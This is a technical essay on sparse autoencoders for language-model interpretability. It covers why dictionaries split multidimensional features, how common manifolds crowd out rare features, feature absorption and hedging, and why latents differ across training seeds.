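With a large enough budget, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need to split a multidimensional feature, but under an L1 penalty, splitting can still lower the loss. The second result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* shows this for a dictionary that already contains an orthogonal basis for the feature and can therefore reconstruct every point. Adding any other unit direction in the same subspace still lowers the average loss.

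Adding a direction can lower the loss because the L1 penalty shrinks the activations. The loss here is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, so in a plane with axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best code makes each coordinate larger than λ too small by λ. A point whose coordinates both exceed λ therefore has the residual (λ, λ). If we add the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the residual is 1.41λ, so raising its activation slightly above zero reduces the reconstruction term by 1.41λ per unit of activation. The penalty rises by only λ per unit, so the total loss falls.

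The general argument is the same. Write c for the coordinates of the new direction in the old basis. On inputs whose coordinates have matching signs and all exceed λ in size, its overlap with the residual is λ‖c‖₁. For a unit vector, ‖c‖₁ is greater than 1 unless the vector is one of the basis directions or its negative. The loss on these inputs therefore falls by at least

(λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)²

The new latent can stay at zero on all other inputs, so the loss on those inputs does not rise, and the average loss over all inputs is strictly lower.

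This guarantee is conservative because it assumes the old activations stay fixed. In the example above, with a radius of 1 and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed fall in loss is only 0.0009. But at the point (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can turn off the latents for both axes and use only the new one, which lowers the loss from 0.131 to 0.095.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The input contains one feature, whose points evenly fill the whole sphere of radius t in its subspace.
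- The penalty satisfies λ < t/√m, so on some inputs every coordinate survives the shrinkage.
- Each input gets the code that minimises its loss, and codes may be negative.

A one-step ReLU encoder can obtain part of the gain even without the last assumption. With a suitable offset, a new latent would be active only on a narrow arc around 45 degrees, where both coordinates are large. This does not show that training would find such a solution.

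The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which do not penalize activation values and therefore cause no shrinkage. If the limit on active latents allows m for the feature, a basis already reconstructs it with zero error, so an extra direction cannot reduce the error.

TopK SAEs nevertheless split features in practice. One possible reason is that different features have to share a fixed number of active latents. If an SAE reconstructs the weekday with one active latent instead of two, it can use the other to represent something else in the sentence. This may reduce the total reconstruction error, even if it adds a small error on the weekday.

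An SAE may also split a concept because it has latents to spare. The same paper trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix. Four latents were active on each input, more than the two or three dimensions of each shape, but individual latents still responded only to parts of the circle and helix. In the experiment with 256 features, an opposing pair of latents for every dimension would have used all 4,096 latents, leaving none to spare. When many latents are spare, a TopK SAE can reconstruct a circle equally well with a basis or with many latents that each cover a small part of it, so its objective may not even determine whether the concept splits.

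### When common concepts take latents from rare ones

Finer tiling uses up latents that could represent other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this trade-off under the assumptions described in the previous section, where each latent serves one feature and different features have perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

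Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents allocated to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on those inputs. The best SAE divides its N latents among the features to minimize this sum.

If every feature were either present or absent along one direction, one latent per feature would be enough. The best allocation of N latents would cover the N most common features, and each added latent would represent a new one. If a feature instead forms a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the autoencoder uses more latents to represent that same feature.

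Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that every feature's loss falls as n^−β. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature, so pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is constant. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the loss on common manifolds falls so slowly that these manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger represents only five times as many features.

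A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more latents, and every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered only about 3 million features, and nearly all its other latents went to the manifold.

The severity of the problem depends on the shape of the manifold. On a circle tiled by n latents, the excess L1 penalty falls as 1/n², so adding more latents soon brings little benefit. On a sphere in m dimensions, the angle between neighbouring directions shrinks only as n^(−1/(m−1)), so tiling can continue to much larger numbers of latents. In the paper's measurements on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

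Hollow spheres may be unrealistic, however, because all their points are the same distance from the origin. When this distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2m latents, the number needed for an opposing pair along each axis. This happened with ReLU SAEs and with JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents are active only above a learned threshold.

A possible explanation is that the encoder's ReLU latents cannot respond to the same narrow arc at every input strength. A latent needs an offset to stay inactive outside its arc. But with a fixed offset, the arc widens as inputs get stronger, and an offset large enough to keep it narrow for strong inputs turns the latent off for weak ones. Without any offset, each latent is active over half the circle. Exact reconstruction with evenly spaced opposing pairs then has a mean L1 norm of 1.273 whether there are 4 latents or 400, so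 finer tiling does not lower the norm.

If so, the encoder limits the splitting, not the sparsity penalty. This limit may still apply to real concepts such as the weekdays, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the weekday circle varies with intensity.

The paper does not establish whether real SAEs lose many rare features in this way. One of its estimates of α comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When latents are ranked by how often they are active, the frequencies fall with a slope of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another, which the paper interprets as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the paper defines the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be negative for both SAEs, which is the harmless case. The estimate is weak evidence either way, because splitting and absorption change how often latents are active.

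The researchers also looked for dense tilings directly, by measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had an extremely similar neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-identical pairs, which could be tilings or duplicates.

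This test would miss milder splitting. If latents are evenly spaced on a circle, there must be at least 26 of them before neighbours have a similarity above 0.97. With seven latents, one for each weekday, neighbours have a similarity of only 0.62. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against very many latents being packed onto one circle, but is compatible with a latent for each day.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

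Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- Capture: a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, with no more latents than the containing subspace has dimensions.
- Shattering: different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many overlapping latents are active in each region, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

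A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provably capture a manifold if its dictionary has enough directions, or atoms, to span the manifold's subspace and no two atoms are too similar. For a plane, the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms must be below 1/3. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one that selects atoms step by step. An SAE that has split the weekdays into seven latents fails the similarity condition, as does one that uses opposing pairs of atoms, so the theorem describes an ideal case more than the SAEs in use.

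They then tested capture on synthetic data with known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, and embedded all 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active.

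The capture score measures how much of a manifold's true contribution the SAE still reconstructs when only a few latents are kept, chosen because their decoder directions best explain that contribution. The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of latents. With many more, they were diluted, with several redundant latents active on each point.

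The peak at four active latents is surprising, because the eight shapes have subspaces of 2.6 dimensions on average, and spanning four of them should take about ten active latents. With only four, each manifold gets one latent per input, which looks more like tiling than capture. The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model would be, since its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and the space has 128. The general pattern, in which an intermediate number of active latents works better than too few or too many, is more convincing than the exact number.

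Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They examined concepts including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. As they used more latents to reconstruct a manifold, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was much larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds.

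Their criterion is somewhat strict, because a ReLU SAE needs more than m latents to reconstruct a centred m-dimensional shape. Two non-negative latents cover only a wedge of a plane, so an SAE with a basis of opposing pairs would also fail the criterion. But this explains only about twice as many latents as dimensions, and the latents also show signs of tiling. Many respond to a limited range of a concept and overlap with their neighbours, as dilution predicts.

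Other dictionaries seem moderately redundant. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* groups similar decoder directions in published SAEs and divides the size of each group by the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance. It reports a median ratio of 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Even unrelated directions would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure ignores the last fifth of the variance. The groups therefore contain some surplus directions, but far fewer than the simulated SAE that used nearly 97 million latents on one manifold.

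### Finding the latents that belong together

If several latents represent one concept, a researcher has to find the whole group. Searching for latents with similar decoder directions is unreliable, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. For seven weekday latents evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbours but −0.90 between those furthest apart.

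Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents according to when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. Each hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the other latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

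The three regimes produce different couplings between latents. Capture gives positive couplings, since the whole group is active on every point of the manifold. Shattering gives negative couplings, and dilution gives a mixture of the two. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold. On the synthetic data, groups of latents based on these couplings matched the true manifolds best when about 8 to 16 latents were active.

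A test on Llama compared five measures of similarity using the top three latents for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity of decoder directions separated them less clearly. This shows that activity can be a better guide than direction to which latents belong together, but the test covered only nine latents, so it does not show how reliable the grouping is across a whole dictionary.

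They also applied the Ising method without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to more than one concept make the groups less distinct.

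A zero coupling between two latents implies that they are independent, given all the others, only if every on-off pattern has a nonzero probability. A TopK SAE violates this condition because it rules out every pattern with more than k active latents. This limit also means that one active latent can keep another inactive, so unrelated latents may appear to exclude each other.

Negative couplings also do not indicate whether a concept is continuous, because seven latents exclude each other whether they tile an even circle or represent separate categories. Finding the group of latents can recover the weekday plane, but it does not establish whether the divisions within that plane correspond to anything.

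### What larger dictionaries add

A larger SAE may have latents that a smaller one lacks because it found new concepts or because it divided old ones more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to investigate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further.

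SAE stitching inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some, called novel latents, improve the smaller SAE's performance, which means they carry information missing from its dictionary. Others, called reconstruction latents, behave like latents the smaller SAE already has and can replace them.

A latent that only divides the circle more finely should not count as novel in the stitching test. Suppose a small SAE reconstructs the circle exactly with four latents, and we insert the 45-degree latent from an SAE with eight. On an input at 45 degrees, the existing latents already reproduce the point, so the inserted one doubles the output and increases the error. It helps only if we remove or reduce the two latents that already covered that region. But if the smaller SAE reconstructs the circle poorly, the same latent could reduce the error and count as novel. Stitching therefore distinguishes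 new information from finer division only where the smaller SAE already reconstructs well.

In their second method, Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are not atomic, and suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other means or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

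The sparsity penalty can explain why an Einstein latent would appear. Suppose Einstein's activation has length one and is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions. Representing it with one latent for each direction requires an activation of 0.58 each, or 1.73 in total, while a dedicated latent requires only 1. If Einstein appears often enough in the training text, this lower total justifies a dedicated latent. The same effect produces a latent at 45 degrees between two axes.

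Decomposition is harder to interpret on a circle. The direction at 45 degrees is a sum of the directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and the direction at 0 degrees is a sum of those at −45 and 45 degrees. A meta-SAE could use either decomposition, and the circle itself doesn't make one pair more basic. The Einstein decomposition is more persuasive because its parts occur separately in many other inputs, but the meta-SAE alone does not establish this, since it has its own sparsity constraint.

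### Arbitrary boundaries and real clusters

Whether a split is arbitrary depends on the data near its boundary. If one latent covers the Monday cluster and another covers the Tuesday cluster, the exact position of the boundary hardly matters, because ordinary text produces no inputs between the clusters. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, rotating all the boundaries together changes the codes of real inputs without changing the loss, so the position of the boundaries is arbitrary.

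Clusters also limit how much splitting helps. If each of the seven weekdays is a single point, one latent per weekday already minimizes the L1 norm, so an eighth latent can't lower it. If the points instead fill a circle evenly, the norm keeps falling as latents are added.

A possible test is to train SAEs of increasing size on activations that vary only in the day and find the size at which the loss stops improving. A plateau at seven latents would favour real clusters, though the curve would probably bend there rather than flatten completely, because real clusters have some width. A plateau at four would be ambiguous, since varying intensity can stop an SAE from tiling at all.

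The weekday latents in Llama probably follow real clusters, since they tend to respond to single days. It is less clear whether month latents do. In a published SAE for Mistral 7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies 77 latents that respond selectively to month names. That is more than six per month on average, so twelve clusters alone cannot account for them. Some latents might distinguish the contexts in which a month appears, and others might divide a cluster at arbitrary places, but the number of latents is not enough to distinguish these cases.

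An SAE can split a concept along real structure that doesn't follow the concept's order, as happens with years. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of their SAEs had latents for the final digit of a year, which were active once every ten years, as well as latents for the decade. An arbitrary tiling of a smooth curve would give each latent one continuous stretch of years. The final-digit latents may arise because Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, which makes the last digit of "1987" a separate token. If so, the split reflects how the year is written as well as when it was.

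## Whether feature absorption is an identifiability failure

Feature absorption can make a latent miss some inputs where its concept is present, even when nothing about the concept is continuous. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* after finding that a more specific latent also supplies the general concept's direction on the inputs the general latent misses.

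Absorption differs from complete splitting, where no general latent remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation concept that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word. They searched the Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

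Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but no SAE classified letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per input, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. They missed fewer words in SAEs with many active latents per input, but were wrong more often.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent for words starting with S that was inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

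Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. Zeroing it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe direction from it. The network was therefore using the latent's S component, not something else about the word.

They turned this into a metric with four steps:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03.
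2. Collect the words on which all these latents are inactive but the probe is correct.
3. For each such word, estimate how much zeroing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

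These rates are probably too low, because the metric doesn't count words where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt. A later benchmark, described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), measures each latent's contribution along the probe direction instead of zeroing the latent. The new metric works in late layers but no longer provides evidence that the network uses that contribution.

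### A parent and a child in two dimensions

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to hierarchy among concepts. Whenever "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". To test this explanation, they trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four perpendicular one-dimensional features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features.

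A smaller example shows why. Let a parent concept add the vector e₁ and a child add e₂, at right angles and with length one. The parent occurs in 30% of inputs and the child in 10%, always with the parent. All nonzero inputs then lie on two rays, one along e₁ and the other along e₁ + e₂. Two dictionaries reconstruct them exactly:

| Input | Share of inputs | Code with e₁ and e₂ | Code with e₁ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2 |
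|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Parent alone | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Parent and child | 10% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

On average, the first dictionary uses 0.4 active latents per input with an L1 norm of 0.40, and the second uses 0.3 with an L1 norm of 0.34. The second dictionary, in which the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, therefore has the lower sparsity penalty. A one-step ReLU encoder can produce its codes exactly, using the weights (1, −1) for the parent latent and (0, 1.41) for the child.

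No other dictionary does as well. Each nonzero input needs at least one active latent, so the average number of active latents cannot fall below 0.3, and only a dictionary with a direction on each ray reaches that minimum. As on the circle, the L1 norm is at least the length of the input, with equality only if the active latents all point along the input. Giving the SAE more latents doesn't help. If we add e₂ to the absorbed dictionary, the codes with the lowest sparsity penalty never use it.

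Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily along a path between the two solutions. Along this path, the child latent supplies a fraction δ of the parent, and the parent latent's activation drops to 1 − δ. Reconstruction remains perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the L1 norm on child inputs is 2 − δ. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, which understates the child latent's activation. With unit-length directions, the norm is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, but only from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

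The dictionary that minimizes the objective is therefore not the one we want. Absorption is possible because the absorbed and wanted dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, but the sparsity penalty always favors the absorbed one, so runs with different seeds should agree. If e₁ and e₂ are the concepts that generated the data, then the dictionary is statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, in the terms of Nelson and colleagues.

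### When the strengths vary independently

The example assumes that the parent and child always have the same strength. Suppose instead that, when the child is present, the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Those inputs then spread over a two-dimensional cone instead of lying on a ray. With the parent-only inputs included, the data range in direction from e₁ to e₁ + 3e₂, where the child is strongest relative to the parent.

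The table gives averages over inputs that contain the child. All directions are scaled to length one, and each code reconstructs its input as closely as the dictionary allows.

| Dictionary | Active latents | L1 norm | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| e₁ and e₁ + 3e₂ | 2.0 | 1.72 | 0 |
| e₁ and e₁ + e₂ | 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.042 |
| e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0 |

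Complete absorption now reconstructs some inputs incorrectly. When the child is stronger than the parent, the direction e₁ + e₂ adds too much of the parent, and a ReLU latent cannot subtract the excess. But partial absorption, with a child direction of e₁ + 3e₂, reconstructs every input and still has a lower L1 norm than the intended pair, e₁ and e₂.

Two nonnegative latents can reconstruct the data exactly only if their directions enclose the cone of data, and the L1 norm is lowest when they lie on its edges. With fixed strengths, the edges are e₁ and e₁ + e₂, so absorption is complete. If the parent could be arbitrarily weak relative to the child, the edges would be e₁ and e₂, and an SAE with two latents would recover the intended pair. Adding a third latent lowers the norm further, so a wider SAE would tile the cone much as it tiles a circle.

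Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption in toy experiments where they let the parent feature's strength vary and trained with an L1 penalty. When the parent and child features both had strength 1, the child latent activated at 1.27 and the parent latent at only 0.22, which implies that the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent feature. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent was off.

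Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another experiment, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The parent latent's activation still fell from 1 to 0.67 when the child was present. On inputs with the child alone, the child latent wrongly added about 0.3 of the parent feature. A lower L1 norm offset this reconstruction error in the SAE's training loss.

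When the concepts vary in strength, different solutions can tie under a TopK SAE's objective. If two active latents are available for this pair of concepts, e₁ together with any direction between e₂ and e₁ + 3e₂ reconstructs every input exactly. The objective then doesn't determine how much of the parent the child latent absorbs, so different runs could return different amounts. This would be an identifiability failure in the strict sense.

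A tight limit on active latents breaks the tie, because absorption lets the SAE use one fewer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features, but that SAE had a tight limit. Their probabilities imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, and the SAE could use only two latents. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the SAE is allowed more active latents than it needs.

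### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

If an SAE is too narrow to give the child feature its own latent, the parent latent is distorted differently. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child feature. The parent occurred alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. The latent pointed mostly in the parent's direction, but it also had a component in the child's direction about a quarter as large.

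Reconstruction error alone explains this mixture. If the latent points at an angle θ from the parent, the variation it captures is

0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest when tan θ = 0.24, close to the observed 0.25. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the child component, because the child feature occurs only when the latent is already active. This mixing is called feature hedging.

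The training objective determines both absorption and hedging, but for different reasons. In absorption, two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, and sparsity determines which one is learned. In hedging, the mixed direction reconstructs better than the pure one. Hedging also affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas in absorption the parent's decoder direction remains correct while its encoder learns to turn the latent off.

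The hedging study by Chanin and colleagues uses this difference to measure hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and measured how much further the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones than along random directions. Hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero with 65,536. Shrinking an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Nested SAEs have less absorption than TopK SAEs, as *Tree SAE* (2026) confirms, but they hedge more because their innermost groups of latents are effectively narrow SAEs.

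### Absorption as failed training

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) argues that non-identifiability is the root cause of absorption. When there are more latents than features, the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions. The paper shows one with nearly zero loss whose directions match none of the true features.

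They explain absorption with a separate argument. Suppose one latent is active for every breed of dog. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, some encoder can also give one breed, such as Border Collies, its own latent and leave the other breeds on the original one. They also prove that when each feature activates exactly one latent, and some latent covers several features, there is a corresponding partial minimum with positive loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder (without changing which features activate which latents) cannot lower the loss.

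This does not explain the parent-child example. The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has no sparsity penalty and treats each feature as if it occurred alone, so it leaves out the inputs on which parent and child occur together. The theorem about dog breeds also shows only that an absorbed pattern is possible, not that training favours it. Finally, a partial minimum with positive loss would be a failure of training, whereas the absorbed dictionary in the parent-child example has the lowest loss.

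One could test which explanation applies by starting an SAE at the unabsorbed solution and training it further. If the objective favours absorption, the loss should fall as absorption appears. If absorption instead occurs because training gets stuck at a worse solution, the SAE should stay unabsorbed. Tang and colleagues found that reinitialising dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, so training can get stuck, but that experiment did not measure absorption.

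Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something close to the opposite, a shared parent direction that replaces the children. Suppose k children are active, each adding the parent direction plus a private part of length α, and each active latent costs λ. Coding every child costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

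λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With one active child there is no such λ, so this collapse can't occur in the example above. Their experiments therefore give little evidence about why a letter latent misses a word. Hedging distorts encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so the two should agree closely when it occurs. Yet they cite the close agreement in their results, a median cosine similarity of 0.94, as a reason to dismiss hedging as an explanation.

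### Hierarchy or a multidimensional concept

A rival explanation for absorption is that the concept has several dimensions and a standard SAE forces it into single directions. A letter latent would then miss "short" for much the same reason that a latent on the weekday circle covers only part of the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* supports this explanation by reporting less absorption in SAEs whose units are groups of directions that switch on together than in standard SAEs.

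The toy experiments show that absorption doesn't require a multidimensional concept, since all their features were one-dimensional and perpendicular. A parent and child together also don't count as a multidimensional feature under the definition of Engels and colleagues. In the example where the parent occurs in 30% of inputs and the child in 10%, two thirds of the inputs that contain the parent lie on the line through e₁. The pair is therefore reducible, because it is a mixture with a lower-dimensional part.

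The same paper varied the number of directions per group in GPT-2. Reducing it from six to two raised the mean absorption score for families such as weekdays, months and colours from 23.9% to 43.4%. The score for first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, still well below the 25.3% of a BatchTopK SAE. This suggests that extra dimensions reduce absorption in the families but have little effect on letters. For letters, most of the benefit may come from removing the reward for switching off single directions within a group, as the hierarchy explanation predicts.

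The result for families is harder to interpret. A group of six directions can hold a curved concept or a parent and several of its children, and in both cases a narrower group would absorb more. The family score also counts a whole group's contribution as one unit, which favours wide groups.

An intervention by Zhang and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Adding a parent direction to the activations of Pythia-160M made words for the parent category more likely, and adding a child direction had the same median effect. They conclude that the effect comes from the family's subspace rather than from one parent direction. But if each child direction contains the parent direction, as they assume in their model, the hierarchy explanation predicts much the same result.

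The two explanations can also apply to the same concept. Suppose all weekday activations share a direction e₁ and each day adds a point on a circle of radius one. A general weekday latent plus one latent for the day would have an L1 norm of 2, while a single latent in the direction of their sum would have a norm of only 1.41. Since every weekday is some particular day, seven such latents would cover every case, so the general latent would never activate and the feature would split completely. By contrast, the letter latents survive because many words are too rare to get latents of their own.

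For first letters, the evidence favours hierarchy. The absorbing latents mostly correspond to single words, so the holes follow word boundaries instead of falling at arbitrary points in a continuous region. Higher absorption in wider SAEs doesn't favour either explanation, since extra latents would produce more word latents if the features are hierarchical and finer tiling if the region is continuous.

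### Whether the same cases recur

Comparing absorbed words across seeds would separate these explanations better. If sparsity and hierarchy determine absorption, the same words should be absorbed in every run that has latents for them. If absorption comes from tile boundaries that the loss does not determine, the absorbed words should differ between runs. They should also differ if training gets stuck short of the optimum, but then the runs should have different losses.

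The comparison between runs has to allow for chance overlap. If each run absorbed a random 20% of words, 4% of words would be absorbed in both runs and 36% in at least one, an overlap of 11%. Frequent words are also more likely to have their own latents in any run, which would raise the overlap even if absorption were otherwise random. A fair test would therefore use only words that have their own latent in both runs, and check whether the letter latent is inactive on them both times.

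None of the studies discussed here reports such a comparison. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives absorption rates over three seeds, but not which words were absorbed. For first letters, the BatchTopK SAEs had a full absorption rate of 21.4% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which could occur whether or not the same words were absorbed each time. For concept families, the TopK SAEs had a mean score of 52.7% with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with a standard deviation of 1.4 points for BatchTopK. One unusual run out of three could explain the larger spread, but the amount of absorption in TopK SAEs could also depend on the seed, as the tie described above would allow.

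## Why different training runs find different latents

Researchers can train the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) several times and check which latents recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

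To count shared latents, Paulo and Belrose pair the latents of two SAEs one-to-one. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Most latents had either a close partner or a nearly unrelated one, with relatively few in between.

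Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10.

Overlap between runs fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between runs, because longer training and fewer active latents both worsen absorption but increase overlap. That fits the account in which the sparsity penalty determines absorption, since absorption should then be similar across runs. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped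 more across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

### Matching rules and training recipes

*Position* reports much higher consistency and the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

These scores are the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions after one-to-one matching, with no threshold and no check on the encoder, so they do not measure what fraction of latents the runs share. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average similarity, the fraction of latents above 0.7 and the strict shared fraction together, which makes such results easier to compare.

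The average similarity between two SAEs can be moderate even when almost no latents match closely. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the average decoder similarity was 0.45, and matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% met the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose. With 50 million tokens, the two matchings gave the same partner for 83% of latents and 29% met the criterion, although reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE.

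Even these figures may be too high for independent runs, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights, which makes agreement easier. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which all used one seed, according to the team that trained them.

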